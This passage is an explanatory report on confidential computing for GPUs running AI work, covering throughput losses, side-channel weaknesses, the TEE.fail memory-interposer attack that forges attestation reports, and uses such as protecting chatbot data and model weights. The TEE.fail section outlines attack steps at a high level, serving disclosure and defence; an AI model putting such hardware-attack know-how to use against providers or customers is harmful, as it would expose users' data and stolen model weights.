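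Training involves more communication. Training steps took 11 to 13 percent longer with 16-bit numbers and 24 percent longer in one test with 8-bit numbers, which speed up calculation but not data exchange.

| Work | GPU | Loss of throughput | Measured by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8-billion-parameter model, one request at a time | H100 | 7% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Several models swapped in and out | H100 | 31–41% | *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* |
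| 8-billion-parameter model, unmodified SGLang | B200 | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 72-billion-parameter model, patched SGLang | B200 | About 1%; 6.5% at worst | Asad and Grunseid |
| 229-billion-parameter model, long answers | Eight B200s | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 397-billion-parameter model | B300 | 1–7.5% | NVIDIA |
| Training, 16-bit numbers | Eight B200s | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

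The B300 figures come from NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, which advertises 98 percent of normal performance, but with short prompts, performance fell by more than 5 percent in four of NVIDIA's seven tests. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they also have an interest in reporting small losses, but they published the bad results along with the good ones.

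Average performance losses can also understate how much extra hardware an operator needs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that the larger of two models could hit its throughput limit at fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode.

None of these tests covers work spread over many machines. GPUDirect RDMA doesn't work in confidential mode on current systems, so data for another machine has to go through main memory and be encrypted on the way. A training job on thousands of GPUs could therefore lose much more than 13 percent.

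### What outside researchers found

Gu and colleagues examined six routes that data takes between the virtual machine and an H100. The contents of most messages were properly encrypted, but some accompanying information wasn't. On the channel that carries management commands, for example, the host could see when the driver sent a command and when the GPU replied. It could also change the markers that show which command comes next, which might make the GPU skip or repeat one.

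How long a transfer took also revealed something about its size, and the signal that the GPU had finished clearing memory was unprotected. The researchers reported these problems to NVIDIA but didn't use them to steal a model or a user's data, so the flaws are design weaknesses more than a working attack.

The route that most machine-learning work uses was the hardest to check. Gu and colleagues could see which keys the closed CUDA library used but could only infer how it protected GPU kernels and their inputs. Census Labs, a security company, found that the attestation process generally worked as expected, but that outsiders couldn't verify some of the firmware it depends on. A valid attestation report proves that the GPU runs firmware NVIDIA approved, but the customer has to trust NVIDIA that this firmware is sound.

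### TEE.fail

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, October 2025) showed that a person with access to the server could attack the CPU's memory encryption, on which GPU confidential computing depends, and forge the evidence customers rely on. A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area such as a confidential virtual machine.

Researchers built a device that fits between a memory module and the motherboard and records the encrypted data passing through. The second-hand parts cost less than $1,000, and assembling them took tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the host's OS kernel, which a dishonest provider already has.

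The attack worked because the CPU always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way:

1. The attacker changes the OS kernel so that the data of interest passes through the monitored module.
2. The device records the encrypted forms of values the attacker already knows.
3. The CPU signs an attestation report, reading some of those values from memory as it does so.
4. The order of the reads reveals the secret signing key.

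With a key from one fully up-to-date Intel machine, the researchers could sign reports for any computer, including one with no protection at all.

The researchers took a genuine report from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer and presented it as their own, together with a forged CPU report, so they didn't have to break the GPU. dstack, a system for running containers in confidential virtual machines, accepted both reports while the researchers' programs ran unprotected. A GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU exists somewhere in the right state, but the customer relies on the CPU's report to know that their own virtual machine is using it. dstack comes from Phala Network, where most of the people who ran the 2024 Hopper benchmark worked.

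The CPU makers don't intend to fix this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. It lists Xeon 6 processors among those affected, the family that Asad and Grunseid used with their B200s, so a newer GPU doesn't solve the problem. AMD also rules out a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Chuang and colleagues report Intel as saying that a software update can't change how existing CPUs encrypt memory.

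NVIDIA had set a higher standard. Two months before the attack became public, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed protection against devices attached to main memory among the company's goals. NVIDIA can't meet that goal alone, because the CPU encrypts main memory.

Customers can reduce the risk by accepting reports only from CPUs they know are in a secure building, and some services have started to check a machine's location this way. These checks require some of the trust in the provider that confidential computing was meant to replace.

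### How it changes the position of the three attackers

Like ordinary passthrough, confidential mode gives whole GPUs to one virtual machine. This exclusive assignment, not the encryption, removes the threat from other users of the same GPU. Census Labs found that MIG wasn't available in confidential mode, so a provider can't divide a confidential H100 among several small customers.

Confidential computing limits what an intruder can do to other customers. The attackers who put malware on NHN Cloud's hypervisors could normally have read the memory of every virtual machine running on them. If those had been confidential virtual machines with confidential GPUs, the attackers could have read only encrypted data through the hypervisor. Confidential computing doesn't stop a customer from attacking the provider, though, and it may make such a customer harder to catch, since the provider can't search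 the virtual machine for malware.

Confidential computing on GPUs is designed to stop attacks by the provider. It is the strongest protection available for GPU work against a remote administrator or a hacker who has taken over the host's OS kernel. It should also block changes to model weights from the host, like those Eclypsium demonstrated. It is much weaker against a provider's technician who has time alone in the server room. Any provider can still switch the machine off, because neither CPU nor GPU makers promise that the service will stay available.

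### What encryption can't fix

Attestation identifies the software that is running but doesn't show that the software is safe. If a GPU kernel in a confidential virtual machine fails to check the length of a request, an attacker can exploit the error just as they could on an ordinary machine. Confidential computing also doesn't stop serving software from mixing up two users' answers or writing prompts to a log.

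Timing leaks also remain. Confidential mode turns off the GPU's performance counters, but the host can still see when encrypted data moves and how much of it there is. Since a language model returns data for each token, a provider could probably estimate the length of an answer. Encryption also doesn't stop leaks through a shared KV cache.

These gaps matter most to people who use a chatbot that someone else runs. The confidential virtual machine protects the chatbot company from its cloud provider. It protects users from the chatbot company only if their own devices check the attestation report and independent experts have examined the software that the report identifies.

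### Who uses it

Microsoft has rented out confidential virtual machines with H100s since 2024. In May 2025, Google announced H100 machines for running confidential containers, according to the blog Unmitigated Risk. Meta runs WhatsApp's AI features on confidential virtual machines and GPUs so that it can summarise messages without being able to read them.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. It uses servers with Apple's own chips, not NVIDIA GPUs. Apple is both the operator and the author of the software, so the system is built to limit what Apple itself can do:

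- The servers have no remote login for administrators, and they delete each request after answering it.
- Apple publishes the server software for researchers to inspect and records every version in a public log.
- An iPhone encrypts its request so that only servers running a version in that log can read it.
- An outside company relays the request, which hides the user's internet address.

The relay also helps against physical attacks. Someone who broke into one server would get a random share of requests but couldn't direct a chosen person's requests to it. NVIDIA's system has no equivalent, because it protects a virtual machine and leaves the design of the service to the customer. But Apple makes the chips, writes the software and runs the data centres, so users depend heavily on one company's honesty and on outsiders' ability to detect dishonesty.

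AI developers also want this hardware to prevent theft of their models. A developer can encrypt the stored weights and keep the key in a separate service that releases it only after receiving valid reports from the CPU and the GPU. NVIDIA recommends this arrangement. A thief who copied the files from the provider's disks could not use them without the key.

In 2024, OpenAI called for accelerators that keep weights encrypted until they reach the GPU. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a study of confidential inference in 2025. Both were plans for protecting weights and did not describe how either company runs its main models. The approach also requires close control of the software inside the virtual machine, because the weights are readable there and in the GPU's memory. An employee who could change that software and get the new version approved could still copy the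 weights.
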